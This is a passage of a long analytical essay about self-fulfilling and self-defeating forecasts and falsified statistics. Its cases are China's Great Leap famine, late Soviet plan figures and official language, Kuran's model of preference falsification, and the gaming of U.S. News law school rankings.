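By early 1959 the leadership had begun to retreat. Mao himself compared the pressure on the peasants with Stalin's, who had "drained the pond to catch the fish". When party leaders met at Lushan in July, the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, wrote Mao a long letter that criticised the campaign and the false reports of high yields. Mao purged him, even though the letter did not mention famine, according to Fan and colleagues.

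Peng was one of the most senior men in the country, so local officials concluded that they could be purged too. They went on reporting high yields and hid the deaths. A few months after the purge, the state collected its share of the 1959 harvest, the largest share of the whole period. Meng, Qian and Yared (2015), in *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961*, think that smaller purchases that autumn could have reduced the death toll. Village grain stores ran out early in 1960, and the death rate peaked that spring.

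Leaders who wanted to dismiss bad news also had a plausible reason. In earlier years local officials had often under-reported harvests to keep grain for their villages or themselves, and the government had campaigned against hidden stores. Leaders could therefore treat high reports as confirming the forecast and low ones as signs of hoarding.

### How the truth reached Beijing

Few independent checks were left. Private markets were closed, so a shortage couldn't show up as a higher grain price. Newspapers printed the record harvest claims known as "sputniks", and local officials staged what visiting leaders saw. The national statistics bureau had no local offices of its own and relied on provincial bureaus, which answered to provincial leaders. Xue Muqiao, the national bureau's former director, later recalled advising the provincial bureaus to report whatever figures their leaders wanted,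 but to keep the real ones in case the central government asked.

In Xinyang, a prefecture in Henan, at least a million people died between October 1959 and April 1960, while local leaders stopped refugees from leaving. According to Fan and colleagues, Mao learned of the deaths in October 1960. He sent senior officials to the provinces and asked his bodyguards to visit their home villages and tell him what they saw. In early 1961 Liu Shaoqi, the second-ranking leader, spent two months in his home region in Hunan and found out how false the reported yields had been.

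The bodyguards were a crude check, but their careers didn't depend on crop yields. In 1961 the government cut its purchases, imported grain and sent millions of workers back to their villages. Meng and colleagues date the first systematic response earlier, to the summer of 1960, but most of the victims were dead by then.

### Counting the dead

Official death rates, published two decades later, rose from 10.8 per thousand people in 1957 to 25.4 in 1960. Bernstein applied these rates to a population of 650 million and estimated about 15 million more deaths than there would have been at the 1957 rate. Demographers doubt the rates, partly because the Leap disrupted the population registers and because the 1957 figure looks too low for a poor country.

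Meng and colleagues cite estimates of the famine's death toll of 16.5 million by Ansley Coale, 30 million by Judith Banister and 45 million by the historian Frank Dikötter. Thirty million would be about one in twenty Chinese, according to the Association for Asian Studies' *China's Great Leap Forward*.

### Weather, policy and false reports

The official explanation was "three years of natural calamities". An and colleagues tested it with provincial data on weather, labour, land and food. They attribute 16% of the fall in output to weather, 29% to the diversion of labour and other resources into industry, and 17.5% to communal dining. They attribute another 52% to excessive grain purchases, which left farm workers too hungry to work properly the following season. Greater use of modern inputs such as machinery offset some of the loss.

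These shares are rough estimates. *The Great Leap Forward*, the 2005 version of Li and Yang's study, attributes 61% of the decline to purchases and diverted resources together, compared with 80% in the earlier paper. Both versions give policy a much larger role than the official explanation did. An and colleagues also cite earlier research showing that similar weather in the past had not caused such large losses.

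But a poor harvest doesn't by itself explain the famine. Meng and colleagues calculate that after the state took its share in 1959, the countryside still had about 2,330 calories per person per day. They estimate that people needed 1,871 for heavy labour and healthy child development, and about 800 just to survive. So the food must have been very unevenly distributed. They also found that death rates during the famine were higher in provinces that produced more food per person, although there was no such link in normal years.

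False harvest figures could have created this pattern, so the researchers estimated each province's output from its weather, soil, land and rural population, based on how these factors related to output in years outside the Leap. The pattern remained with these estimates, and it also appeared across 511 counties when the researchers measured the famine's severity by how few people born during it were still alive in 1990.

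Meng and colleagues argue that the state fixed its purchases in advance and took a larger share from fertile regions. In their example, two regions each need 100 tons of food. The state expects harvests of 240 and 163 tons, so it plans to take 106 and 29. Then both regions have a bad year and grow only 200 and 136. The fertile region keeps 94 tons and goes hungry, while the less fertile one keeps 107. In the historical data, death rates were higher in provinces where the harvest fell further below what planners would have expected from past growth. They estimate that this mechanism explains 32% to 43% of the famine deaths.

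In that example, even an honest forecast can cause a famine if the state takes grain based on it and won't adjust when the harvest comes in. Meng and colleagues regard exaggerated reports as an additional cause, since such reports would have raised planners' expectations. They argue that a flexible system could have cut purchases after a bad harvest. That would have required officials to know how large the harvest was.

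Fan and colleagues object that the system had been flexible before. After the floods of 1954, the state cut its grain purchases in Hubei province from 1.95 million tonnes to 1.5 million and sent grain in. Between 1954 and 1962, the state generally bought less from provinces with worse harvests, except in 1959 and 1960. A rigid procedure can't easily explain why purchases stopped adjusting to harvests in just those two years, but false reports can.

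### Ambitious officials

Kung and Chen (2011), in *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura*, tried to measure how much ambition drove the excessive purchases. They compared provinces run by full members of the party's Central Committee with provinces run by alternate members, who ranked just below. Farley (2011) explains in *Displays of Loyalty* that alternates could still hope to become full members, while full members had little left to gain because the Politburo was largely reserved for veterans of the revolution. Kung and Chen reported that excess purchases were about 3% higher under alternates and that rank alone explained about 17% of the excess death rate.

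Those numbers are no longer safe to use. The editors of the American Political Science Review published an expression of concern under the same title, *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura* (2023). They warn that the paper may contain errors that make its core findings unreliable, and add that, according to Kung and Chen, the original data are unavailable. In *The Emperor Strikes Back* (2014), Kung had returned to the question by comparing leaders ranked just above and just below the line between the two kinds of member, much as researchers compared pupils around the cut-off in Wisconsin. He again found that rank affected purchases. But China had only about two dozen provinces, so few leaders can have been close to the line.

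The general claim about incentives doesn't depend on these studies, because officials could see that Mao had punished cautious officials and promoted enthusiastic ones. There is no reliable estimate of how many deaths these incentives caused.

### Whether Beijing knew

Fan and colleagues try to infer what each level of government knew from what it did with grain. Beijing decided how much each province had to send elsewhere. From 1958, provincial officials decided how much of the remaining grain to sell back to hungry villages. In 1959 the provinces that suffered most sold more grain back, so their officials evidently knew about the shortage. Yet on most measures those provinces also sent more grain out. Beijing did not clearly take less from the worst-off places until 1961.

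This could mean that the central government didn't know, or that it knew and didn't care. Fan and colleagues reject the second reading because peasants were the party's base and Mao eventually reversed the policy. But by their own account, a few reports of shortages reached Beijing in 1959. The leadership told local officials to deal with the problem, and some months later accepted their word that they had.

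Historians who have worked in the archives judge officials more harshly. Zhou (2016), in *Re-examining the History of the Great Famine in China through Documentary Evidence*, finds that the Leap's failure was soon evident and that officials deliberately ignored it. Dikötter writes in *Mao's Great Leap to Famine* that Mao received many reports of the horror and in March 1959 ordered the party to take up to a third of the grain, much more than before.

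Bernstein takes a middle position. He contrasts China with the Soviet famine of 1932–33, when the state deliberately took as much grain as it could, regardless of what happened to the peasants. In China he sees misjudgement based on false reports, followed by concealment. But he wrote in 1984, before most of the archival evidence was available. The most likely interpretation is that Mao knew of serious hunger in 1959 but not how far it had spread, and that he had made it dangerous for anyone to tell him.

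### Lying under pressure

The forecast of plentiful harvests helped to cause the shortage, because it led the Chinese state to take grain, move farmers and leave land fallow. The false reports themselves can be explained without performative prediction. Mao wanted good news and officials feared for their careers, so they lied, as Soviet managers also did about their plans. But these motives don't explain why the harvests shrank, since many rulers receive flattering statistics without any effect on crops.

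The forecast was therefore self-defeating as a prediction of the grain in the fields, but it was self-fulfilling on paper because officials reported roughly the harvest it predicted. If reported harvests always match the forecast, every forecast is a fixed point of the reports, and the forecaster's measured error is zero regardless of the actual harvest.

Grain deliveries were misleading too. The state bought more grain in 1959 than in 1958, even though the harvest was smaller. Anyone who judged the year by deliveries to state granaries would have thought it was a good one. The delivered grain was real, so lying alone doesn't explain why the forecast seemed to be confirmed. Deliveries rose because the state had acted on the forecast, just as Captain Deployment recorded more crimes because she had sent extra patrols.

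Still, fear did more than prediction to keep the loop going. A forecast that causes hunger would normally be found out within a season, because hunger is hard to miss. The retreat of early 1959 suggests that this was beginning to happen until Mao punished Peng. Villagers knew what they had grown, provincial officials knew enough to send grain back, and some statisticians had the true figures in a second set of books. But a county official who knew that his own villages were starving could not safely find out whether the next county was starving too, or propose that they refuse the levy together. China no longer had a shared, accurate account of the harvest, but much of the knowledge survived in separate places, so the government could later correct the figures.

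Whether China also lost track of its goals is less clear. Beijing made grain deliveries a political test, and many local officials met their quotas while the people the grain was supposed to feed went hungry. This was goal displacement, but other officials risked punishment by secretly releasing grain from state stores. If Mao didn't know how bad the famine was, accurate figures could have saved millions of lives in 1959. But if Dikötter is right that Mao had already put industry and grain deliveries ahead of the peasants' survival, better statistics would have made much less difference.

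## Official language and plan figures in the late Soviet Union

In its 1961 programme, the Soviet Communist Party forecast that the country would overtake the United States in production per head by 1970 and would largely have built a communist society by 1980. The forecast was also the party's stated goal. The country missed both dates, and people joked that in 1980 they got the Olympic Games instead of communism. By then, party leaders were speaking of "developed socialism", a stage with no fixed end.

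Millions of people nevertheless kept voting for resolutions about building communism. Fear was a weaker motive here than in Mao's China, where it explains much of the false reporting. By the 1970s, a Soviet official with poor results might lose a bonus or a post, but hardly ever his life.

### What a vote did

The anthropologist Alexei Yurchak, who grew up in Leningrad, offers another explanation in his 2005 book *Everything Was Forever, Until It Was No More*. He starts from the philosopher J. L. Austin's distinction between performative utterances, which carry out an act ("I apologise"), and constative ones, which describe something and can be true or false ("the meeting began at six"). Many utterances are both. In Yurchak's example, a vote at a party meeting states the voter's opinion and is also an act with consequences under the rules (described in Humphrey 2008, *The 'Creative Bureaucrat'*).

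Yurchak argues that after Stalin died in 1953, the act of making an official statement came to matter much more than the opinion it expressed. Stalin had publicly ruled on which ideological statements were correct, and nobody took over that role. Officials drafting speeches could no longer be sure that a new phrase was acceptable, so it was safer to reuse phrases that had already appeared in print. Writers copied whole blocks of text from one document to the next, and particular nouns acquired compulsory adjectives. Yurchak calls this language "hypernormalised".

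The historian Sheila Fitzpatrick retells several of his cases in her London Review of Books review, *Everything Was For Ever, Until It Was No More* (2006). One is Masha, who sat on her school's committee of the Komsomol, the party's youth organisation, in the mid-1980s. She had liked the official style since childhood because it sounded serious and unclear, and she learned to write it so well that she often couldn't explain her own text in ordinary words.

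At Komsomol meetings, members always answered yes to the question "Do you support the resolution?" Yurchak interprets this as confirming that they understood they had to go through the ritual. Local secretaries often appealed to friendship, saying that if everyone turned up and voted, they could all avoid trouble and get on with what interested them, sometimes including rock concerts organised by the same committee. Most members thought of themselves as normal people. They were embarrassed by "activists", who took the resolutions literally, and thought people with dissident leanings were slightly crazy. Someone who treated the text as true was therefore nearly as awkward to have at a meeting as someone who called it false.

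Such a vote is close to Hoffman's third simulacrum level, though the voters were often helping a friend rather than proving their loyalty. Although anyone could predict the result of every vote, the leadership could not learn from it how many people wanted what the resolution said.

### Believers among the voters

In the Radio Svoboda interview *Alexei Yurchak* (2023), Yurchak rejects the idea that everyone was pretending. He says people who ignored the wording of a resolution could still care about their work as doctors, teachers or space engineers, and that voting allowed them to take part in a life that made sense to them. He compares voting to not telling a friend who has been seriously ill how terrible he looks, since the aim is to support the friend rather than describe him.

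Some of his informants were committed socialists. Igor, a Komsomol organiser in the provinces, despised the organisation's formalism but valued its concern for the common good, and thought the government was there to provide free hospitals and good schools. Andrei, a Komsomol secretary in Leningrad, held Lenin sacred. University of Chicago Magazine's *Man or mushroom?* quotes him blaming the country's problems on "later distortions of Lenin's policies", on Stalin and on Brezhnev. A belief like this is hard to test, because those who hold it blame every failure on the people who carried out the plan rather than on the plan itself. Andrei still lost his belief in the late 1980s, and called the loss his personal tragedy.

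It is unclear how many people were like Igor and Andrei. Yurchak advertised in newspapers for diaries and letters, and most of those who replied were well educated and in their thirties or forties. Kormina, in *A Review of Alexei Yurchak, Eto bylo navsegda, poka ne konchilos*, says that his typical figure is a Leningrad engineer who uses the Komsomol to get ahead. Yurchak replies to such complaints that he never meant to portray an average Soviet person and thinks the idea absurd. That is a fair defence of the book, but it means we can't use the book to estimate how widespread these attitudes were.

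Humphrey objects that the content of official language mattered greatly to the officials who produced it. Her evidence is the memoirs of Georgii Smirnov, who rose from a Cossack village to be deputy head of the Central Committee's propaganda department. He and his colleagues fought over drafts, sometimes over single words, because the wording of a party text could decide policy. Smirnov lost these fights in the later Brezhnev years and fell ill, and Mikhail Gorbachev then brought him back as a speechwriter. He presents his own career in a good light, but such bitter arguments would make no sense if nobody had cared what the texts meant. Humphrey thinks mechanical copying was mainly a habit of the middle ranks. She also finds that the style Russians called "wooden" was already in use in the first years of Soviet rule, well before the change Yurchak describes. *The rule of reality and the reality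 of the rule* likewise argues that Yurchak misrepresents the Stalin period.

The official goal had lost its meaning in the meetings where ordinary members were supposed to endorse it. This left a small number of officials, to whom it still meant something, arguing in private about what it should be.

### Targets that came true

A Soviet plan target was both a forecast of a factory's output and a legal order to produce it. Harrison (2010) notes in *Forging Success* that a director whose monthly output fell 1% short lost a bonus worth 20% to 50% of his basic salary. Planners based each new target largely on the last result, so a good year led to a higher target, an effect economists call the ratchet.

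Suppose a factory can make 110 units a year, its first target is 100, and the planners set every later target 3% above the previous year's output. A director who makes 110 in the first year earns one bonus and then faces a target of 113.3, which he can't reach. If he makes exactly what the plan demands, his targets are 100, 103, 106.1 and 109.3, and he earns four bonuses. The planners appear to forecast output accurately in all four years, although the factory could have made more each year. In performative prediction, each of these targets is called a fixed point, and the planners can't tell from its accuracy how much the factory could make.

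Directors also hid resources in case supplies failed or the target suddenly rose. Harrison's cases include a textile factory near Vladimir that met its plan with equipment the planners didn't know about, and an Uzbek cotton farm that used undeclared land to make its yields look higher. Planners knew directors did this and could respond by setting targets they believed were too high, so a director with no reserves had to miss the target or lie.

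### Padded returns

Soviet officials called invented output in reports *pripiski*, or "add-ons". Harrison studied 59 trials for this offence in 1946 and 1947, and 88 cases that party investigators upheld between 1943 and 1962. Where the records are detailed enough, the invented output averaged 25% of the plan in the trials and 22% in the investigations. These were probably among the worst cases, since courts and investigators had reasons to pick out serious ones. Former Soviet officials who had emigrated told researchers that small falsifications were common but large ones were rare, because too many people were checking.

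A supplier who reported goods he hadn't made usually needed the buyer's help, since the buyer would notice that nothing had arrived. In Cheliabinsk the false reports concerned flats, whose tenants had no reason to help. In the last days of 1960 the city's leaders certified 36 blocks of flats as finished, although they lacked floors, plaster, water and heating, and some had no roofs. The residents protested and the press criticised the city, but the provincial party defended the officials responsible.

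The largest public scandal began when the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev forecast that the country would match American meat consumption per head by 1965. Deliveries would have to rise from 8 million tons to more than 20 million. Aleksei Larionov, the party chief of Riazan province, promised to lead the way and at first reported huge increases. His province slaughtered animals it needed for later years, and officials counted the same meat again as it moved between provinces. Other regions copied his promises. But the meat didn't reach consumers, and the scandal broke in January 1961. Larionov shot himself. As with the Chinese harvest reports, acting on the forecast used up the resources needed to fulfil it, though here the result was a meat shortage and not a famine.

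Uzbekistan's cotton fraud lasted longer. *Legitimation through Self-Victimization* (Cucciolla, 2017) reports that the Soviet state paid each year for between 270,000 and 340,000 tons of cotton that didn't exist, and lost almost four billion roubles between 1976 and 1983. Official harvests were then mostly between five and six million tons, so roughly one reported ton in twenty was fictitious. After Leonid Brezhnev's death in 1982, investigators from Moscow broke up the fraud. The cases officially involved more than 20,000 people, and by January 1985 the party had removed 40 of Uzbekistan's 65 provincial secretaries.

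The investigation corrected the figures but did not produce an account that both sides accepted. In 1989 the Uzbek press, which had condemned the fraud, began to print accusations that the two chief prosecutors had extorted confessions, some by torture. The leaders of independent Uzbekistan later presented the affair as the last great Soviet repression. Cucciolla regards this as a politically useful distortion, but some of the confessions could have been forced even if the reported cotton did not exist.

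The practice did not depend on Soviet ideology either. In 2010, IWPR's *High Targets, Low Outputs, Say Uzbek Farmers* quoted a farmer in independent Uzbekistan as saying that officials were "ordering us to pick cotton that doesn't actually exist". The country had changed its official language, but its officials still had to meet cotton quotas.

### How fast the economy grew

Padded returns exaggerate the size of an economy, but not necessarily its growth. If every report is 5% too high in every year, the growth rate comes out right. The economist Alec Nove proposed in 1956 that this was roughly true of the Soviet Union, an idea known as the law of "equal cheating". Harrison's evidence counts against it, because the frauds came in waves that peaked during the war, in 1952 and in 1960. But even if padding rose from 5% to 10% of real output over a decade, it would add less than half a percentage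 point a year to reported growth.

Official growth figures were too high by much more than that, mainly because of prices. Suppose a factory makes 100 coats at 50 roubles each, then changes the buttons, calls the coat a new model and charges 55. If statisticians treat the higher price as higher quality, they record 10% growth, even though the factory still makes and reports only 100 coats.

The CIA recalculated Soviet growth, largely from published figures for physical output. Inside the Soviet Union, the economist Grigorii Khanin made his own estimates with little official support. He could not publish them until February 1987, when he and the journalist Vasilii Seliunin wrote in the magazine *Novyi Mir* that national income had grown six- or sevenfold since 1928. The official figure was ninetyfold, which works out to about 8% a year over 57 years, compared with just over 3% for Khanin and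 Seliunin's estimate.

| Period | Official growth per year | CIA estimate | Khanin's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1965–70 | 7.7% | 4.9% | 4.1% |
| 1970–75 | 5.7% | 3.0% | 3.2% |
| 1975–80 | 4.2% | 1.9% | 1.0% |
| 1980–85 | 3.5% | 1.8% | 0.6% |

The columns aren't strictly comparable, since the official measure left out most services. The CIA also depended on Soviet data, so its estimates were only partly an independent check, and some émigré economists thought they were still too high. But all three columns show growth slowing by more than half. If Khanin was right, the economy had almost stopped growing, but a Politburo member who read nothing except official statistics could tell only that it was in trouble.

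### A crowd that misjudges itself

Economic statistics can't show whether people want the system that produces them. The economist Timur Kuran's model of how a whole society can misjudge this is based on preference falsification, which means misrepresenting in public what one wants because of how others may react. In the model, each person has a threshold, the number of others who must already be protesting before they join. Living Economics' *Private Truths and Public Lies* calls a list of people ordered by threshold a "threshold sequence".

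In a hypothetical group of ten workers, nine would like a different government. The first will protest even if nobody else does. The second and third will each join if they see two people protesting. The fourth needs to see three, the fifth four, and so on up to the ninth, who needs eight. The tenth supports the government and will never join. Only the first worker protests, because none of the others who want change see enough protesters to join.

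Now the police arrest a friend of the second worker, and she becomes angry enough to join a single protester. Two protesters are enough for the third worker to join, and three are enough for the fourth. The crowd grows until nine of the ten workers are in the street, though only the second worker has changed her mind. If the third worker had needed to see three protesters instead of two, the crowd would have stopped at two, but nobody could have seen that difference beforehand.

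Before the arrest, each of the nine sees one protester and may reasonably think that most people are content. Each knows what she wants but is wrong about what the group wants. Their expectation is also self-fulfilling. If all ten expect one protester, there will be one, but if they had all expected nine, there would have been nine, even with the original thresholds. As with the depositors at Merton's bank, the same underlying facts can lead to either of two very different outcomes.

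Kuran's model fits the surprise of 1989, when communist governments fell across Eastern Europe within months. Soon afterwards the Allensbach Institute, a German polling organisation, asked East Germans whether, a year earlier, they had expected such a revolution. About three-quarters said it had taken them completely by surprise. But the model can't predict when a revolution will happen, because nobody can observe the thresholds in advance. Researchers can also invent thresholds afterwards to fit any uprising, or the lack of one.

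Researchers can partly measure hidden preferences with a list experiment. They ask one random group how many items on a list they support, and ask another group the same question with a sensitive item added to the list. No one has to reveal which items they support, but the difference between the two groups' averages shows what share of people support the sensitive item. Philipp Chapkovski and Max Schaub used this method in Russia in 2022 to measure support for the war in Ukraine. Support was about two-thirds when they asked directly and just over half when they used the list. Some people were evidently hiding their opposition, though far fewer than in the example of the ten workers.

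In the Radio Svoboda interview, Yurchak compares telling a Russian pollster "I am for" the war to raising a hand at a Komsomol meeting. He adds that opponents of the war who read that 80% support it conclude that they are alone, and that this changes later answers. If he is right, published polls help produce the agreement they measure.

### Why the collapse surprised people

Kuran and Yurchak both explain why the end of Soviet communism came as a surprise, but they disagree about what people had been thinking. Kuran argues that citizens knew they disliked the government and hid it, while Yurchak argues that most had not asked themselves whether they disliked it and lacked a common language for asking. Kuran comes closer to Yurchak's view when he adds that people have little to build their private opinions from where nobody voices objections.

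Concealed preferences alone don't easily explain how Soviet citizens voted in 1991. In a March referendum, about three-quarters of voters supported keeping a renewed union, although six of the fifteen republics refused to take part officially. In Ukraine, about 70% voted yes. That December, after a failed coup in Moscow, more than 90% of Ukrainian voters chose independence. Both ballots were secret, so few people can have been hiding their views in March. But the March question was vague, and most Ukrainian voters also said yes that day to a second question about their republic's sovereignty. Most likely, many people had no settled preference in March and formed one in response to later events, which is closer to Yurchak's account.

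Yurchak wrote in the London Review of Books that he was explaining why nobody expected the Soviet collapse, not what caused it. He was replying to Fitzpatrick, who had misread him as claiming that language brought the Soviet Union down. Platt and Nathans (2011), in *Socialist in Form, Indeterminate in Content*, answer that the conditions that made a collapse possible must be part of its cause. They list other conditions that accompanied the empty official language, such as absenteeism, drinking at work, corruption and reliance on informal trade. Falling oil prices, national movements in the republics and Gorbachev's reluctance to use force also contributed to the collapse. A few people did foresee the end. The dissident Andrei Amalrik argued in the late 1960s that the Soviet Union wouldn't survive the century, but he expected a war with China to destroy it.

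According to Yurchak, Gorbachev broke the circle of copying when he began to judge official language by outside knowledge and let others do the same. Humphrey stresses that the ideas behind his reforms had a long history inside the party, among officials who had never stopped caring what the words meant. Either way, the first large break came from the top rather than from a crowd of people who had suddenly realized how many they were.

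### "Hypernormalisation"

Yurchak's word is best known from *HyperNormalisation*, a 2016 BBC film by Adam Curtis. In the film's version, everyone in the late Soviet Union knew the system was failing, but nobody could imagine an alternative, so they all pretended things were normal. Commentators have since applied the word to many countries where official statements seem false but people carry on as usual.

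Yurchak's original term is narrower and more useful than the popular version. It refers to official language that becomes more rigid as people copy it, and it explains how a text can lose its meaning without anyone deciding to deceive. The popular version loses this explanation because it brings back the idea that everyone was pretending, which Yurchak denies. It also leaves out people like Igor, who saw the hospitals and schools as real achievements.

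The popular version also mixes up two kinds of official language that work in nearly opposite ways. Soviet texts repeated one message about one promised future, while Yurchak says that Russian propaganda under Vladimir Putin offers many contradictory messages. After a missile destroyed a Malaysian airliner over Ukraine in 2014, Russian state media put out a series of incompatible explanations, and he thinks the aim was to persuade people that nobody could find out what had happened. A Russian viewer of those broadcasts had no single official story to believe, ignore or hold the government to, whereas a Komsomol member could ignore a resolution and still know what the party claimed to be building.

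## Law school rankings and what law schools aim at

Unlike Soviet factory directors, who had to meet their targets by law, American law schools began to work towards a magazine's targets without being ordered to, even though most of their deans openly criticised the magazine's method. U.S. News & World Report first ranked law schools in 1987. According to Texas Law's *Measuring What Matters* (2025), that list covered 20 schools and was based on the opinions of a small group. Since 1990 the magazine has published an annual ranking that combines opinions with statistics.

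Applicants use a law school's rank as a forecast, though it isn't worded as one. They can't try a degree before spending three years and a great deal of money on it, so they take a high rank to mean able classmates, good teaching and a job at the end. If employers and able applicants act on the rank, they help to make the forecast true.

### The formula

*Do Rankings Matter?* (Sauder and Lancaster, 2006) describes how U.S. News ranked law schools in the early 2000s, using weights its editors chose themselves. Surveys of a school's reputation among legal academics, lawyers and judges made up 40% of its score. Another 25% came from how selective it was, including its students' college grades and their scores on the LSAT, the law school admission test. Graduates' success in finding work counted for 20%, and the school's resources, including the number of library books, counted for 15%.

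Although the ranking combined several measures, Stephen Klein and Laura Hamilton calculated in 1998 that the median LSAT score of a school's new students could alone account for 90% of the differences in rank. Overall scores were bunched in the middle, so a tiny change in score could move a school several places. In a typical year about two-thirds of the top 50 schools changed rank, mostly because of what Sauder and Lancaster regard as statistical noise.

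### Last year's rank in this year's survey

Few deans or judges know much about most of the country's nearly 200 law schools. When U.S. News asks them to rate a distant one, its rank from last year may influence their rating. Stake and Alexeev (2015), in *Who Responds to U.S. News & World Report's Law School Rankings?*, call this an "echo effect". They found signs of it among law professors and lawyers, particularly for lower-ranked schools. An earlier study by Richard Schmalbeck found that a fall in rank did not damage a school's reputation score the next year, so the effect may be weak for some schools or slow to build.

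Suppose that 60% of a school's score comes from facts and 40% from a survey in which people repeat last year's score. If the school permanently improves the facts by 10 points, its score is up 6 points in the first year, 8.4 in the second and 9.36 in the third. It eventually ends up 10 points higher, as it would without the survey. If the school instead falsely reports a 10-point improvement for one year, it gains 6 points that year and keeps 2.4 of them the next year and almost 1 the year after. The survey adds no information about the school, but it makes the gain from lying last longer.

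Stake and Alexeev found no survey or statistic that was a complete echo of the ranking. But even if everyone who fills in the survey is sincere, a partial echo makes the ranking look better supported than it is, because readers see professors and lawyers agreeing with the magazine and may not realise that those professors and lawyers have been reading it.

### Nineteen applications a place

Sauder and Lancaster measured how applicants respond to rankings by comparing each school with itself in different years between 1996 and 2003. A famous name or a pleasant city can't explain their results, since neither changes much from year to year. For a school in the top 50, rising one place brought nearly 19 more applications. It also raised the share of applicants with LSAT scores of 160 or more by 0.13 percentage points, and the share of admitted applicants who enrolled by 0.18 points.

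The University of Wisconsin's law school fell from 23rd to 43rd in 1997, and its applications then dropped from 1,915 to 1,536. Applications to top-tier schools were falling by an average of 9%, which would account for about 170 of the 379 it lost. The fall in rank plausibly explains the other 200 or so, or about ten applications per place.

Deans feared a spiral in which a lower rank would bring weaker students, who would then lower the rank further. Sauder and Lancaster found evidence of one, since each extra percentage point of high-scoring applicants later raised a school by about half a place. But their two estimates together imply that the spiral is weak. A fall of ten places lowers a school's share of high scorers by 1.3 percentage points, which then lowers its rank by about another two-thirds of a place. Lost donations or a damaged reputation could add to the fall. The research was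 funded by the Law School Admission Council, which runs the LSAT and campaigned against the rankings, though larger effects would have helped its campaign more.

Later studies found that rankings influenced applicants even less. The law professors Brian Frye and Christopher Ryan compared changes in schools' ranks with changes in applicants' preferences the following year. Bloomberg Government's *U.S. News Law School Rankings Aren't Useful Anymore to Applicants* reports that they found no real correlation, and Above the Law's *Students Just Don't Care About U.S. News Law School Rankings Anymore* (2024) reports that the two often moved in opposite directions. Frye and Ryan accept that a change in rank may take more than a year to affect a school's prestige. A study of all law school applications from 1989 to 2017, described in Credit Slips' *Law School Rankings* (2022), found that rankings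 mattered mainly at the very top, for Harvard, Stanford and Yale. Applicants probably respond to rank, but less than deans believed when they reorganised their schools around it.

### What the deans said in private

The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder spent more than a decade asking people in law schools what the rankings had changed. According to GSRA's *Engines of Anxiety* (2016), their book of the same name draws on more than 200 anonymous interviews with deans, admissions officers and others. An earlier paper of theirs, reported in Inside Higher Ed, covered administrators at 75 law schools, dozens of prospective students and 15 years of admissions data.

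Administrators described schools that had moved scholarship money from students who needed it to students with high scores. The ranking formula encouraged this because it used the median LSAT score. At a school with a median of 165, a new student with 166 helps the median as much as one with 176, and a student with 164 hurts it. A school that cares about its rank will offer money to the applicant with 166, even if the one with 164 is poorer and more promising in every other way. *Law School Rankings and Federal Policies Regarding Disclosure About Affordability* notes that some admissions decisions make sense only as attempts to raise figures like the median score.

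Careers offices shifted from advising students to getting as many graduates as possible counted as employed. Schools spent far more on marketing, including brochures for the people who filled in the reputation survey. Some schools had tried to serve a local community or students from unusual backgrounds, but the ranking formula gave them no credit for it.

This evidence comes from administrators' recollections, and most of the administrators disliked the rankings. Every accredited law school was ranked, so there was no unranked group for comparison. Sauder and Espeland used business schools as a partial substitute, since several publications rank them in different orders. Business school deans felt less pressure from any one list because a school that did badly in one could usually point to another. This supports the idea that U.S. News influenced law schools so much partly because it had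 no serious rival.

### False figures and managed ones

Some law schools lied about their students' test scores and grades. In 2011 the University of Illinois found that its law school had reported false figures for several classes. For the newest class, it had claimed a median LSAT score of 168, when the true median was 163. The American Bar Association (ABA), which accredits law schools, fined the law school $250,000. Villanova University admitted in the same year that its law school had knowingly inflated its figures. The Law School Admission Council had every student's real score, so a false median was easy to expose once someone checked.

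Far more schools raised their figures without reporting anything false. In 2002 Dale Whitman, then president of the Association of American Law Schools, listed several methods. Schools encouraged candidates with no chance of admission to apply so that they could reject them and appear more selective. They kept the first-year class small and later filled the empty places with good transfer students, whose LSAT scores didn't count. They also gave unemployed graduates temporary jobs around the time of the employment count.

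Stake and Alexeev explain how gaming the rankings for one year can help a school in later years. For example, a school might raise its median LSAT score from 160 to 164 by shrinking its entering class. Its higher rank would then attract stronger applicants, so the next year it could return to its old size and keep some of the gain. The school would have spent money and turned students away without improving its teaching.

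### When the rank becomes the goal

A dean who games the ranking may still have the same goals as before. One dean told Sauder's research team that a better rank was worth having because it would bring better students and give them more opportunities. If U.S. News stopped ranking law schools, that dean would have no reason to keep pursuing a better rank.

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen thinks the rankings changed what many applicants wanted. In *Value Capture*, Nguyen (2024) describes people whose values are rich, subtle or still forming, and who enter a setting that offers a simple version of those values, usually a number. They then base their decisions on the simple version without adjusting it to their own circumstances. In an interview quoted by Daily Nous (2026), he gives the example of someone who goes to school for love of learning and becomes obsessed with their grade average. Similarly,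 a law school applicant might begin with a vague wish to do some good through the law, but after seeing the rankings, want the highest-ranked school that will take her.

A dean who games the rankings would stop if there were no reward, but a captured applicant would still prefer the school ranked 9th to the one ranked 12th even if it made no difference to her career. Nguyen doesn't consider people captured if they use a ranking as a tool. For example, somebody who wants to work for immigration reform may need a school with enough prestige to give her influence, but will accept a lower rank in exchange for better training in activism.

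His account includes people who never notice the change. In what he calls "application capture", a student still sincerely says she cares about justice but makes every practical choice by looking at the rankings. Asking her about her goals would not reveal the problem. This resembles goal displacement, except that the measure has replaced the aim in a person's own thinking and not only in an institution's procedures.

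Most of a person's values come from outside, and Nguyen doesn't object to that. He worries about values that people can't adjust, because people normally improve their goals by living with them and noticing what absorbs or bores them. When he took up rock climbing, he tried to advance up the standard scale of difficulty and was miserable. He began to enjoy it when he looked for elegant climbs instead. An applicant can't adjust the U.S. News formula in this way, because a ranking is useful to a large institution only if it means the same thing to everyone. Recommendation systems may also change what people want, but they can show each person something different.

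His evidence for value capture is Espeland and Sauder's study of online discussions, in which most prospective law students seemed to care about rank for its own sake. People who join such discussions are probably keener on rankings than other applicants. Value capture is also hard to distinguish from a sensible choice. The legal journalist David Lat recalls that about 30 years ago he simply picked the highest-ranked school that admitted him, which was Yale (Lat, in *Stanford Ends Yale's Reign As The #1 Law School*). He might well have chosen Yale even if he had thought carefully about his own aims. If most applicants chose as he did, a one-place change in rank should have changed the number of applications by far more than 19 at schools that received a couple of thousand. Value capture describes some applicants well, but nobody has measured how many.

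### What outsiders gained

Before 1990, applicants relied on advisers, acquaintances and a few guidebooks, and a school with poor results had little reason to publicise them. In 1990, U.S. News complained that compact disc players were easier to compare than professional schools. One of the few deans who favoured the rankings told researchers that deans could once praise their programmes as they liked, and that the numbers made it "harder to pull the wool over people's eyes".

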